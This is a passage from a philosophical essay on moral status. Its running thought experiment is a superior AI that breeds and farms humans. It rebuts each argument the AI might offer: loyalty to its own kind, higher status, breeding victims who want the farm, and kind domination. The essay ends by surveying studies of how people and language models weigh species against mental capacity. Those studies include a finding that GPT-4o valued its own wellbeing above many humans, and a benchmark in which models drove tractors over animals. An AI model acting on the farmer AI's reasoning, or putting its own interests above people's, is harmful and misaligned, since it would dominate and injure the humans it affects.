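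They borrow an example from McMahan in which scientists enhance some chimpanzees until they can reason, and these "Superchimps" come to outnumber the ordinary ones. If status depends on what is normal for a species, every ordinary chimpanzee gains status without changing at all. Lee and George could reply that a being's nature does not depend on statistics, but they would then need another way to tell which nature it has.

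The AI might see some merit in this view, since it isn't specific to humans and would protect an AI whose training had gone badly wrong, provided that AIs form a rational kind. But it is unclear how long the view would protect the humans on the new farm. If the AI bred them for so many generations that they became a separate species, none of whose members could reason, they would no longer belong to a rational kind. On this view, the early years of the breeding programme would be wrong, but farming the resulting species might not be.

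### Genes for moral agency

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao has tried to find a physical feature that nearly all humans share. Grau (2010) explains in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account* that Liao thinks a being has rights if it has the genes for moral agency and those genes are active and working together properly. The being does not have to be a moral agent or even have the potential to become one. It also does not have to be human, since a machine with something functionally similar would qualify.

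Grau objects with the case of Betsy, a girl whom radiation has left conscious but unable ever to become a moral agent. Her parents are relieved when doctors say that she has the genes for moral agency, but that other damage prevents them from having their effect. Months later, the doctors discover that they mixed up two sets of results and that Betsy is missing one of those genes. She thinks, feels and behaves just as she did before, but Liao's account no longer gives her parents any reason to think that she has rights.

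Under this account, the AI would violate rights if it gave every embryo on its farm a drug that stopped the genes from having their effect. If it deleted one of the genes instead, the account would give it no reason to stop. It is hard to believe that so much could depend on the AI's choice of method.

Grau also thinks the account protects too much. Liao allows that a cabbage with these genes properly built into it might have rights. Grau imagines such a cabbage with further damage that prevents it from ever thinking or feeling, and points out that people would apparently have to rescue it before a great ape. A lawnmower with equivalent but permanently broken software would even come before Betsy. Grau thinks the genes are valuable for what they normally produce, and sees no reason to value them in a being where they can produce nothing.

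In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) argues that these objections fail and criticises Grau's suggestion that people should openly favour their own species instead. Liao can fairly say that he offered only a sufficient condition, so Betsy may have rights for some other reason. But that other reason would then explain her rights, and it might make the appeal to genes unnecessary.

### Being someone's child

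According to Jaworska and Tannenbaum, Eva Kittay holds that a relationship, being someone's child, is enough for full moral status. This covers every human ever born, whatever their mental capacities.

This is also the account an AI has least reason to accept. Moral status is supposed to give reasons to every moral agent. A father has a special reason not to kill his son, but a stranger must also have a reason not to kill the boy. Jaworska and Tannenbaum point out that a Martian would have no such relationship with a human infant, and so would lack any reason that depended on it. An AI would lack those reasons too.

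McMahan finds an indirect reason to protect disabled humans that would apply even to Martians. Parents and siblings love their disabled relatives and are committed to caring for them, and everyone ought to respect those commitments. So the AI should not take a disabled man away from a mother who loves him. But this reason protects him largely for her sake, so it does not protect a child whom the AI has bred in an artificial womb and whom no human knows about.

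Some philosophers who think of morality as an agreement suggest that reasonable people could refuse any agreement that left their children, or anyone else they cared about, unprotected. If the AI wants to live on agreed terms with the adults it has released, they can insist that it close the new farm. This might work well in practice, but critics doubt that protection obtained this way is for the child's own sake.

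Jaworska and Tannenbaum's own proposal also starts with carers, but the reasons it gives apply to everyone. A beginner who picks out notes on a piano in order to learn is playing the piano, though incompletely. Similarly, when a mother and baby play a game of smiling in turn, and she is trying to bring the baby up to reason, the baby is incompletely following a rule. They argue that many humans who will never reason fully can also follow rules in this way, because their carers can sensibly treat reason as a standard to aim towards. A dog can flourish completely without reason, so its owner has no similar standard.

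The capacity belongs to the child, just as someone can be able to play squash when there is nobody to play with. An AI would therefore have to respect it even in a child it had hidden from all human contact. But the proposal shows only that the child has a higher status than a dog, and Jaworska and Tannenbaum do not claim that it guarantees full moral status. The AI could accept the proposal and still deny that the child has a right not to be farmed.

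### The human prejudice

None of this would be necessary if being human mattered in itself. Singer denies that it does. According to *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), a Crooked Timber blog post by a critic in the audience, Singer suggested at a conference that year that a rational alien attending in human disguise would have more in common with him than a person with severe cognitive disabilities would.

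The British philosopher Bernard Williams took the opposite view in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help for that reason alone, without first asking whether the people inside are self-aware or can plan for the future. On Singer's view, they would in principle have to look at each individual's characteristics.

Williams denied that favouring humans implies they are more important from the point of view of the universe. He thought the universe has no point of view. Humans are simply more important *to us*, which is not surprising, since we are human.

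Williams also denied that appealing to being human is like racism. When racists have to justify themselves, they seldom stop at "he's black". They add false claims about intelligence or character that serve to keep them in power. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Williams also argued that the only question there could be about animals is how humans should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how whites should treat them is already prejudiced, because black people can answer for themselves.

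The first of these contrasts is not very reassuring, since Williams himself noted that a critic could take it to show how deep the prejudice goes. McMahan thinks favouring one's own species is remarkably like racism. Sharing a species with someone does not involve personal ties, common values or cooperation, and most people are only slightly more closely related to a disabled stranger than to a chimpanzee. He allows that shared species membership might justify some partiality, but probably not much.

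McMahan also doubts that most people really believe that being human is enough, because many of them accept abortion. Williams's answer is that a human embryo is not yet a human being, any more than a cow embryo is a cow. He recalled the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark that a man who had been promised a chicken dinner could complain if he got an omelette made from fertilised eggs. This answer is less convincing for a fetus that is already conscious, which is the case McMahan has in mind.

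Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defends a similar position, which he calls *humanism*. He holds that people have reasons to care about human beings that they do not have to care about other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. Both claims cover humans born with severe cognitive disabilities. His view would settle how humans should treat the people on the new farm. An argument against the AI would also need the claim that being human gives people rights against non-humans, and it is harder to see why a non-human should believe that.

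### Williams's superior visitors

Williams also discussed Nozick's superior visitors. He was not sure they pose a problem for meat-eaters, whose argument may rest on how little animals understand rather than on how far behind us they are. In any case, he thought if the visitors wanted us for food, it would be "quite crazy" to argue about what they were entitled to do. He quoted the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down.

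This is sensible advice for anyone facing a tiger, but the AI, unlike a tiger, is a moral agent. The woman can fight back and still want to know whether the AI is wronging her, just as a robbery victim might.

Williams thought a gentler case was harder. Suppose the visitors are kind and reasonable, and have far more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much pride in one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams compared the resisters to Basque separatists, who appeal to loyalty to their own people. He believed we already rely on the same kind of loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human, but have not had to spell it out because no other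 species on Earth could make a similar appeal.

The collaborators might say that they share universal moral principles with the visitors and that these matter more than loyalty. Williams warned that fair-minded visitors might conclude that humans will never improve and that their part of the universe would be better without them. The collaborators might then feel reluctant, but they could not be sure that their reluctance was not just another prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

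Singer replied in *Practical Ethics* that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor, and that what matters is which side is right. Julian Savulescu, an ethicist then at Oxford, also rejected Williams's defence. His essay, subtitled *What Do We Owe the Gods?*, is about how humans and enhanced beings should treat each other.

Singer seems right that choosing a side does not show that the side deserves to win. But the resisters do not have to rely on loyalty. They can say that beings who reason are entitled to run their own affairs, a universal principle that the visitors ought to understand. Williams moved too quickly from the claim that universal principles might count against humanity to the suggestion that humanity would then have only loyalty to appeal to.

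### Whether an AI could say the same of AIs

If loyalty to their own kind justifies humans in favouring humans, an AI can apparently say that AIs matter more to *it*. Williams could not reply that humans really are more important, because he thought that things are important only from someone's point of view. On his account, the AI would be applying the resisters' ethical idea to a different group.

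Humans might question whether AIs are the sort of group whose members have reason to be loyal to one another. Two AI systems from rival companies may have little in common except that both run on computers. An AI that learned from human writing and worked with people for years might share more values and more of its life with humans than with a machine from another planet, which would give it a reason to be loyal to humans. But a thousand cooperating copies of one AI would probably have stronger ties to one another than most humans have to strangers, so this reply will not always help.

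Loyalty can affect whom one helps first, but it does not cancel the rights of everyone else. A mother may give the last seat in a lifeboat to her own son rather than to her neighbour's, but she may not kill her neighbour's son for his kidneys, however much more she loves her own. Likewise, a government may pay pensions only to its own citizens, but it may not enslave foreigners to fund them.

So an AI loyal to other AIs might reasonably repair their data centres before human hospitals, but it would not be entitled to breed humans and kill them for a compound that AIs found useful. Nor could it justify the killing as self-defence, because the humans on the farm are not attacking it.

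The same limit applies to people. A firefighter may be justified in saving a child before a calf because he and the child are both human, but that does not by itself justify breeding calves for slaughter. A farmer who appeals to loyalty also has to show that the calf has no right not to be farmed. If he says it has no such right because it lacks reason, he faces the argument from marginal cases again. Williams did not claim that loyalty excuses everything people do to animals, and he conceded that critics of the human prejudice often have a point about particular policies.

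Loyalty therefore gives other humans a strong reason to rescue the people on the new farm, but gives the AI no reason to release them. To be owed release, they need a right based on something the AI can recognise in them, such as their capacity to suffer. If that capacity is enough to protect a baby who can feel but cannot reason, the farmer will struggle to explain why it does not also protect a calf.

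## Whether a higher status would permit farming

Suppose the woman accepts, after resisting the point so far, that the AI has a higher moral status than she does. The AI could then claim several things, ranging from a place ahead of her in a lifeboat to a right to farm her, but none of these claims follows from higher status alone.

| What the AI claims it may do | What it has to add to its higher status |
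|---|---|
| Save its own kind first | Higher status gives a being a stronger claim to help |
| Kill a human in an emergency | Higher status also lowers the number of lives that must be at stake before killing is justified |
| Use a human for a benefit | A gain to a higher being, and not only the prevention of a disaster, can justify harming a lower one |
| Farm humans routinely | The same is true of a permanent practice, and people whom the AI breeds for it have no claim against it |

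Most people would give the last place in a lifeboat to a human rather than a dog. Terrill takes this as a sign that persons have a special status, but it need not be. DeGrazia prefers to do without levels of status, and Douglas notes in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that, on that view, some beings can still be owed more than others. Even if a superior AI may take the last place ahead of a human, that doesn't mean it may throw out a human who already has a place, let alone kill her once they are both safe.

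Emergencies sometimes justify killing. If sacrificing a few workers were the only way to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town, Agar thinks it would be right to sacrifice them. A higher status might make such killings easier to justify, but on McMahan's invented figures the number of lives that would have to be at stake would fall only from about 1,000 to 900 or 950. Emergencies of this size are also rare, so an AI that could kill only in emergencies could not maintain the steady supply a farm needs.

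### Emergencies and opportunities

Agar thinks humans have more to fear from what he calls *supreme opportunities*, in which sacrificing someone is the best way to obtain a large benefit, than from supreme emergencies, in which it prevents a terrible harm. Supreme opportunities come up far more often, and people already act on them by eating animals for taste and nutrition and using them in painful and lethal medical experiments.

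People do not treat one another like this. Strict rules limit what researchers may do to human subjects, and these rules seem right even when breaking them would bring great benefits. Agar considers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice a person for benefits to other persons:

- **Reason:** persons are capable of practical reason.
- **Rank:** nobody else involved has a higher moral status than they do.

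As long as there are no superior beings, humans are protected whether the protection comes from having reason or from having the highest rank. If a superior being arrived, humans would still have reason but would no longer rank highest, just as the tallest girl in a class loses that position when a taller one joins, even though her height hasn't changed. Humans would therefore keep their protection only if it comes from reason rather than rank.

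Agar prefers the explanation based on status because it fits how people treat living things below them. People find it acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits, and to experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for serious human diseases. In both cases, the difference in status seems to permit sacrificing the lower being to benefit the higher one. Agar thinks Kant could still be right that no benefit to one person justifies sacrificing another, provided that nobody of higher status is involved.

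He expects superior beings to find many such opportunities. Researchers use monkeys because monkeys are closely related to us, and enhanced humans might find ordinary humans ideal for the same reason. That reason would not apply to an AI, but another of his would. Humans have found uses for many things that are useless to apes, and a much greater mind might find uses for human brains and bodies that we cannot think of.

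Agar wants to show that creating superior beings would be wrong, not to recommend any of this. He assumes that such beings would treat humans exactly as humans deserve. On his view, the people they sacrificed would have a complaint only against whoever created the beings, not against the beings themselves. He compares this to a future in which climate change has made food scarce and officials ration what is left by fair rules. Those who go hungry should blame the people who caused the shortage, not the officials.

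### What our treatment of animals can support

The argument for the explanation from rank depends on people being *right* to use animals as they do. Agar moves quickly from the claim that people find the monkey experiments acceptable to the claim that morality permits them. Anyone who thinks the experiments are wrong has only the carrot example to go on. A carrot cannot be harmed and has no moral weight of its own, so the example doesn't show when one may sacrifice a being that matters.

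This is a serious weakness, because the point in dispute is whether humans are entitled to use animals. Harris would say that since a superior being clearly may not experiment on us, we should doubt our right to experiment on monkeys. Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, is largely sympathetic to Agar but describes the way people treat animals as abuse "to a grotesque degree". Sparrow takes this abuse as evidence of what superior beings would be likely to do to us, which is hardly evidence that they would be entitled to do it.

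Someone can approve of the monkey experiments without preferring the explanation based on rank. Monkeys lack practical reason and also rank below the humans who benefit, so the experiments are permissible under either explanation. A better test would involve beings that lack practical reason but do not rank below those who benefit.

Suppose a laboratory kills twenty healthy wild dogs to develop a vaccine for other wild dogs. No dog outranks another, so if rank explained who is protected, this would be as wrong as killing twenty people to develop a vaccine for other people. Most people who accept animal experiments at all would think it much less wrong. Practical reason can explain the difference, because people have it and dogs do not. Agar could reply that a being is protected only if it has reason *and* nobody involved outranks it. That would fit every case, but so does reason alone, so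 the cases give no grounds for adding the second condition.

Agar reports a suggestion from Douglas that if the difference in status between humans and a superior AI were real but small, it might matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar doubts that it would be small. The differences we know of, between things that feel nothing and animals and between animals and persons, greatly affect how one may treat each group. He also returns to his example of a language school, where introductory and intermediate students learn quite different material even if the best introductory student knows almost as much as the weakest intermediate one.

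That is harmless when only lessons are at stake. It would be much harder to justify if the school could use the best introductory student for medical research because she knew slightly fewer words than the student in the next room.

The explanation from reason has its own weakness, because superior beings might deny that humans have reason. Sparrow argues that what people count as practical reasoning depends on their way of life and on the abilities they regard as normal. Beings that lived for 100,000 years might think humans couldn't hold a thought long enough to reason properly. Beings that communicated directly from brain to brain might struggle to recognise that humans were making moral claims. Sparrow points out that people already deny that children are persons, even though children can reason to some extent.

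The comparison with children is more reassuring than Sparrow suggests. Adults don't let a six-year-old sign a contract, but they don't think this permits them to experiment on her. The AI in the example could not easily claim to have missed the woman's reasoning, since it has been arguing with her.

### Losing immunity to harm

Douglas (2012), replying to Agar in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls the loss that humans would suffer a "meta-harm". They would become more liable to permissible harm, and this might be bad for them even if no such harm ever occurred.

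Agar thinks humans would get little in return. Researchers use monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but doctors would give a monkey the resulting treatment only after treating every human patient. Douglas objects that Agar assumes superior beings would always treat humans justly, yet compares them with real people, who often mistreat animals. Douglas thinks Agar should compare them with imaginary people who never do anything to animals that morality forbids. If morality required those people to make up for any harm they did, their existence might leave animals no worse off.

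The same objection applies to Agar's claim about what superior beings may do. If people often mistreat animals, their conduct is a poor guide to what a gap in status permits.

Douglas also argues that creating superior beings could be right even if it left humans worse off. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no people, and a godlike observer who can add people. Adding them would make the animals worse off and more liable to be sacrificed, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not clear that adding them would be wrong. The case for creating superior beings might be stronger if they were enhanced humans, since those humans would themselves gain protection.

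Elsewhere Douglas makes the related point that ordinary humans could lose some immunity to harm without the overall distribution of immunity among beings getting worse. As an invented example, suppose ten humans each have an immunity of 10. Five are enhanced and rise to 15, while the others fall to 8. The total rises from 100 to 115, so someone who cares about the total will not think the change is for the worse, though someone who cares most about the least protected still will.

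This is a fair reply to Agar, who asks whether anyone should create superior beings, but it does little to justify farming by the AI. A rise in the total doesn't settle what a superior being may do to one of the five who lost by it, and a fall from 10 to 8 doesn't leave that person open to farming. To justify the farm, the AI would have to show that her immunity had fallen almost to nothing.

### People who would not otherwise exist

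A farm that runs for generations has to breed its victims, and the AI may argue again that they would never have existed without it. If that argument justified farming them, it would also justify Nozick's couple, who meant to eat their child.

Nozick noticed that if people lost their taste for meat, this defence would apparently require those who cared about animals' welfare to force themselves to keep eating it. By the same reasoning, if the AI learned to make the compound in a laboratory, it would still have a reason to keep breeding and killing people for their own good.

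The defence seems to rely on the *person-affecting principle*, that an action can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off overall than they would otherwise have been. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that the principle is false. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, she may end up no worse off, but it can still be wrong of him to decide for her. Bales also uses a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life at all.

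Even if the principle were true, it would not excuse the killing, because breeding the woman and killing her are separate acts. She would never have existed if the AI had not created her, but once she is alive, sparing her on her thirtieth birthday would give her perhaps fifty more years of life. Killing her then leaves her much worse off than letting her live.

The AI might argue that creating her and killing her must be judged together, because it would not have created her if it could not kill her later. But she never agreed to those terms. Nozick suggests examining what is wrong with a system that lets parents do anything to a child as long as they would not have had the child otherwise and the child's life is still better than none. Such a system would allow the most to parents who set the harshest conditions for having a child, because they could truthfully say that they would not have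 had the child without them.

The AI's higher status does not make the defence succeed. If its rank entitled it to kill humans for the compound, it could also kill humans it found in the wild, so who bred them would be irrelevant. If its rank does not entitle it to kill them, breeding them does not either. The woman's claims might weigh less against a superior being, but the AI's having created her would not be the reason, just as the couple's having created their child does not weaken the child's claims against them.

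### Breeding people to want the farm

The AI could remove another objection by changing what people want. Suppose it breeds humans who all love the settlement, do not want to leave, though its gates are open, and volunteer eagerly and without fear to give up their tissue at thirty.

Nozick asked whether it would be all right to use genetic engineering to breed "natural slaves" who were contented with their lot, and whether the domestication of animals was something similar. If only felt experience matters, breeding such slaves seems unobjectionable. He wondered whether a full account would also need an idea of a life that is not degraded, but he left the question open.

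Bales gives a fuller answer while discussing the reverse case, in which humans build AIs to be their willing servants. To make the example as favourable to the humans as he can, he supposes that the servants are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, so nobody has overwritten any earlier wishes. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

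One of Bales's reasons is that a servant of this kind has no wishes independent of what humans want. It wants to vacuum only because some human wants a clean room, and to cook only because some human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Most people would say that she lacks independence even if she is happy, and the servant is even less independent, because she at least has some wishes that have nothing to do with her husband.

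Another reason concerns where the wishes came from. Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann works hard by nature. Beth does not, until the dean hypnotises her and makes her mind like Ann's in the relevant respects. Even then, only Ann seems to be self-governing. Everyone's desires have outside causes, and Bales does not think this alone undermines autonomy. He thinks autonomy depends on whether whoever shaped a being's desires respected it as an agent or treated it as a tool.

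Both reasons apply to people whom the AI has bred to want to be farmed. Their eagerness reflects what the AI wants and is little evidence of what is good for them. They might also volunteer only because they have never wanted anything else. An AI that took their consent seriously would help them develop other interests before asking again, which would defeat the purpose of breeding them this way.

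The AI's higher status creates a problem for part of Bales's argument. He thinks willing servants lack self-respect. One sign of this, which he takes from Schwitzgebel and Garza, is a readiness to die for somebody's trivial wish. Such a servant seems not to recognise that it is its master's moral equal. But if the AI has a higher status than humans, a human who puts the AI's interests first may be right about their relative status.

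Bales's more basic argument does not depend on equality. A servant whose every wish comes from its master fails to recognise its own value apart from that master's whims, and even a being of lower status has such value. The woman could accept that the AI matters more than she does and still have reason to want a life centred on something other than the AI.

Bales admits he might be wrong. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended willing servitude, and Bales wonders whether autonomy matters only because of something peculiar to human psychology. That doubt matters less here because the people on the farm are human. Bales also claims only that there are strong reasons against creating willing servants, which other reasons might outweigh. But the reasons against the farm seem stronger, because the AI's volunteers die at thirty, while the servants Bales describes live on and enjoy their work.

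The argument does less to protect cattle. People bred Labradors to enjoy retrieving, and Bales does not think this wrongs the dogs, because they have plenty of wishes of their own and lack the sophisticated agency the argument concerns. A farmer could say much the same of a placid breed of cow, but that would only defend how he bred the cow and would not justify killing it.

### A kind master

Suppose, finally, that the AI kills nobody and causes no suffering. It keeps people healthy, lets them marry whom they like, and asks only for a few hair clippings. Speaking in 1970 about computers taking control, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this would be a disaster, because a kind owner's pets are not free.

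Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A democratic government interferes with its citizens when it taxes them but need not dominate them, because they can challenge its decisions and ultimately remove it.

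Nobody could remove the AI. It might consult people about everything and do whatever they asked, but they would get their way only as long as it chose to let them. Kant objected to living at somebody else's mercy for much the same reason, but Sparrow goes further and considers an AI that is certain never to *want* to harm anyone. He concedes that this case pushes our intuitions to their limits, but still thinks such an AI would dominate people, since it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

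This seems too strict at first, because a man could smother his wife while she slept, yet she is not his slave if she is certain that he never will. Sparrow could answer that the law also restrains the husband and that his wife can leave him, whereas nothing restrains the AI and humans may have nowhere else to go. This is a good answer, but it suggests that the problem is less the AI's strength than the lack of any check on it.

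The AI may not have chosen to be so powerful, and being powerful is not an act, so it may do nothing wrong just by having power over people. But it could give people control over something it needs, or build institutions that could overrule it. If it could do this without unreasonable sacrifice and chose to keep people dependent on its goodwill, it would be responsible for their dependence.

People might feel the effects even if the AI never misused its power. Pettit suggests that citizens free from domination can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people would instead try to please the AI, as dogs and cats please the humans who feed them, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

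Sparrow thinks that actual pets are enslaved too. One can doubt this about dogs, which form few judgements about how they should be governed, and still agree with him about humans. Pettit's definition refers to people's own judgements of their interests, and humans would still make such judgements however much higher the AI's status was.

The AI might reply that its judgement is better. Douglas describes a possible argument of this kind in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015). People usually think they may set up political institutions too complicated for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. Beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might therefore have a right to replace our institutions with their own, even if this shut us out of politics.

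But those who make decisions for a child are supposed to make them for the child's good. A guardian who spent his ward's inheritance on himself could not defend this by saying he understood money better. Superior judgement might therefore justify the AI in preventing a war that humans were about to start, but it could not justify breeding and confining humans for the AI's own benefit, even if none of them suffered or died.

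Sparrow allows that people might sometimes be wise to agree to become an AI's pets, for example if the alternative were starvation. But they would need some way to change their minds later, which pets do not have.

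## What people and AI models judge about unequal minds

Several arguments about the AI's farm rely on what most people would say about an imaginary case. Psychologists have tested some of these claims, and researchers have begun to put similar cases to AI models. The results can show which intuitions people share and which attitudes models have absorbed from human writing and later training, but not who is right. Most people could be mistaken about what they are morally allowed to do to pigs, and a model that learned from them could repeat the mistake.

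### Killing a few to save many

Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) ran ten studies with 4,662 participants in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* to test whether people hold the view in Nozick's formula. In the first study, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed ten healthy ones to find a vaccine. Each participant read about a single species and rated the killing from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

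The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.35 for chimpanzees and 4.85 for pigs. If people were simply utilitarian about animals, the rating for pigs should have been close to 7. A quarter of those who read about pigs said no number of saved pigs could justify killing ten, while 65% of those who read about humans said the same of humans.

In another of the studies, 142 people judged every combination of pigs and humans. The table shows how many thought the killing was right.

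| | To save 100 pigs | To save 100 humans |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 10 pigs | 80.3% | 85.9% |
| Kill 10 humans | 4.2% | 51.4% |

Most participants therefore gave pigs something like Nozick's status 3, since they would sacrifice pigs for other pigs. But only about half gave humans status 1, at least when ten deaths would prevent a hundred. The researchers did not ask about killing ten humans to save a hundred superior beings, so the results don't show whether people might accept status 2 for themselves.

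### How much depends on species

Caviola and colleagues tested whether people protect humans more because they think humans have better minds. They asked 233 people about killing either ten chimpanzees or ten humans with cognitive disabilities so severe that they were less intelligent than the chimpanzees. Participants accepted that the chimpanzees had the better minds but still found killing them more permissible, with an average rating of 4.43, against 3.47 for killing the humans.

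Sentience doesn't explain the difference either. In another study, the researchers described puppies with an extremely high capacity for pain and patients in a permanent vegetative state who would never feel anything again. Participants were more averse to harming the puppies than the patients, yet they rated killing the puppies as more permissible (3.80 versus 3.10).

Mental capacity does make some difference to people's judgments when species stays the same. The researchers told 625 people about aliens called Atlans, who either had language, culture and long-term plans or acted purely on instinct. Killing ten Atlans to save a hundred was rated about 3.9 if they were advanced and 4.4 if they were not. It made no difference whether the Atlans could feel pleasure and pain, which Singer thinks matters morally, though the researchers suspected that their description of suffering was not a good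 test.

The advanced Atlans had minds much like ours, but the rating for killing them was about a point higher than the rating for killing humans in the first study, which used the same story. The two studies had different participants, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that, for many people, reason gives a being some protection against sacrifice but less than being human does. The woman's appeal to reason may therefore not state what everybody already believes.

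In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) examined the same question in six studies with 2,217 people. In one case, a human and a chimpanzee were both dying and there was only enough medicine for one. Participants favoured the human whatever the mental capacities of the two, although they also gave some weight to capacity. Many also thought every species should put its own members first.

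The AI could quote those participants to the woman, since their principle implies that it should put other AIs first. But they were judging whom to help, not whom it is acceptable to farm.

Children prioritize humans over animals less strongly than adults do. In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues investigated this difference in the United States and Spain. Adults may have learned part of their preference for humans from how people around them treat animals. If so, a child raised on the AI's farm might also learn to see it as normal.

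### Minds above our own

Much less evidence exists about how people judge beings superior to humans, and most of it concerns whether people think such beings would be good. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with about 3,900 people. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Both started with very low intelligence and became far more intelligent after a scientific breakthrough. Participants rated the character's morality before and after the change.

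Participants thought both had become more moral, and the rise was about 0.9 points greater for the AI on a seven-point scale. In later studies, Myers and Everett defined intelligence only as skill at achieving one's goals, whatever those are. Participants still expected a more intelligent AI to understand morality better and care about it more.

Many AI safety researchers would call it a mistake to assume that a cleverer AI will be morally better. They accept the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goals. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI models tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but they attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training rather than intelligence. People who make that assumption might be too ready to follow Agar's recommendation and take the AI's word about their own moral status.

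In two of the early studies, however, making the AI more intelligent also made it seem more dangerous. Myers and Everett also cite a 2022 experiment in which people associated superhuman mental ability from brain technology with immorality and saw those who had it as less human. People may therefore trust a superior machine more than a superior human.

Harris is probably right to be confident that his readers would say a superior being isn't entitled to use us, but none of these studies tested that question.

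People also don't seem inclined to rank AIs above themselves. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), they routinely exclude AIs from moral concern, though they show more concern for an AI that seems autonomous, helpful or able to have experiences. In *Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, 1,163 people judged 30,238 descriptions of artificial beings that varied in eleven features, and all eleven affected how wrong it seemed to harm such a being.

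### Whether AI models rank by species or capacity

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models the same tests that psychologists had given to people. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

At first the models seem to give species even more weight than people do. When they could save only one of two boats, one carrying a human and the other dogs or pigs, they nearly always saved the human, even when the other boat held a hundred animals. Adults had a weaker preference for humans, and children a much weaker one.

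The results changed when the researchers stated the mental capacities of a dying human and a dying chimpanzee. When the two had equal capacities, all seven models were indifferent. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, five models preferred to save the chimpanzee, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick remained indifferent. The 296 people who had answered the same questions favoured the human every time. Most of the models also strongly preferred a more capable human to a less capable one, whereas people preferred the more capable human only weakly.

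Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species, and that they save humans from sinking boats because they assume humans have better minds. A model that consistently put capacity first would save a superior AI before the woman. But the researchers warn that mentioning capacity may have made the models give it weight. The models might have responded the same way to an irrelevant trait.

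The same work also tested four models with prompts to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models refused or objected to 95% of the prompts about dogs, cats and dolphins, but on average complied with 59.4% of those about pigs, cows and chickens. This difference is hard to explain by mental capacity, since pigs are about as intelligent as dogs. It seems to reflect Western eating habits.

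Models' rankings of humans and AIs are also odd. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used a model's choices between outcomes to estimate how much of one good it would trade for another. GPT-4o's choices implied that its own wellbeing was worth more than that of many humans, including an average middle-class American. They also implied that lives in Pakistan were worth more than lives in China, which were worth more than lives in the United States. No theory of moral status supports that order, so it would be unwise to treat the value GPT-4o's choices placed on its own wellbeing as an insight.

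Researchers can instead choose the ranking they want. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a rule to minimise harm first to humans, then to animals, then to robots, partly because people consider harm to humans more serious. An AI trained to follow this order would be safer for the woman to live with, but the training would not give it an argument that the order is correct.

### What models do to weaker beings

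A model's statements about animals may not match how it treats them. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little fuel. One set of instructions said that the drivers' morality would count towards their score, without defining morality, and the other didn't mention it. Neither said that harming animals would affect the score.

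The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality counts | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

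The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% when morality counted, but its results can't be compared because the other test had a fault. All nine models steered around rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, including boars more often than pigs. Pigs are domesticated boars, so neither species nor mental capacity explains the difference between them well. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farm animals partly because they are somebody's property.

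The moral instruction was also easy to undermine. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, with no mention of animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%.

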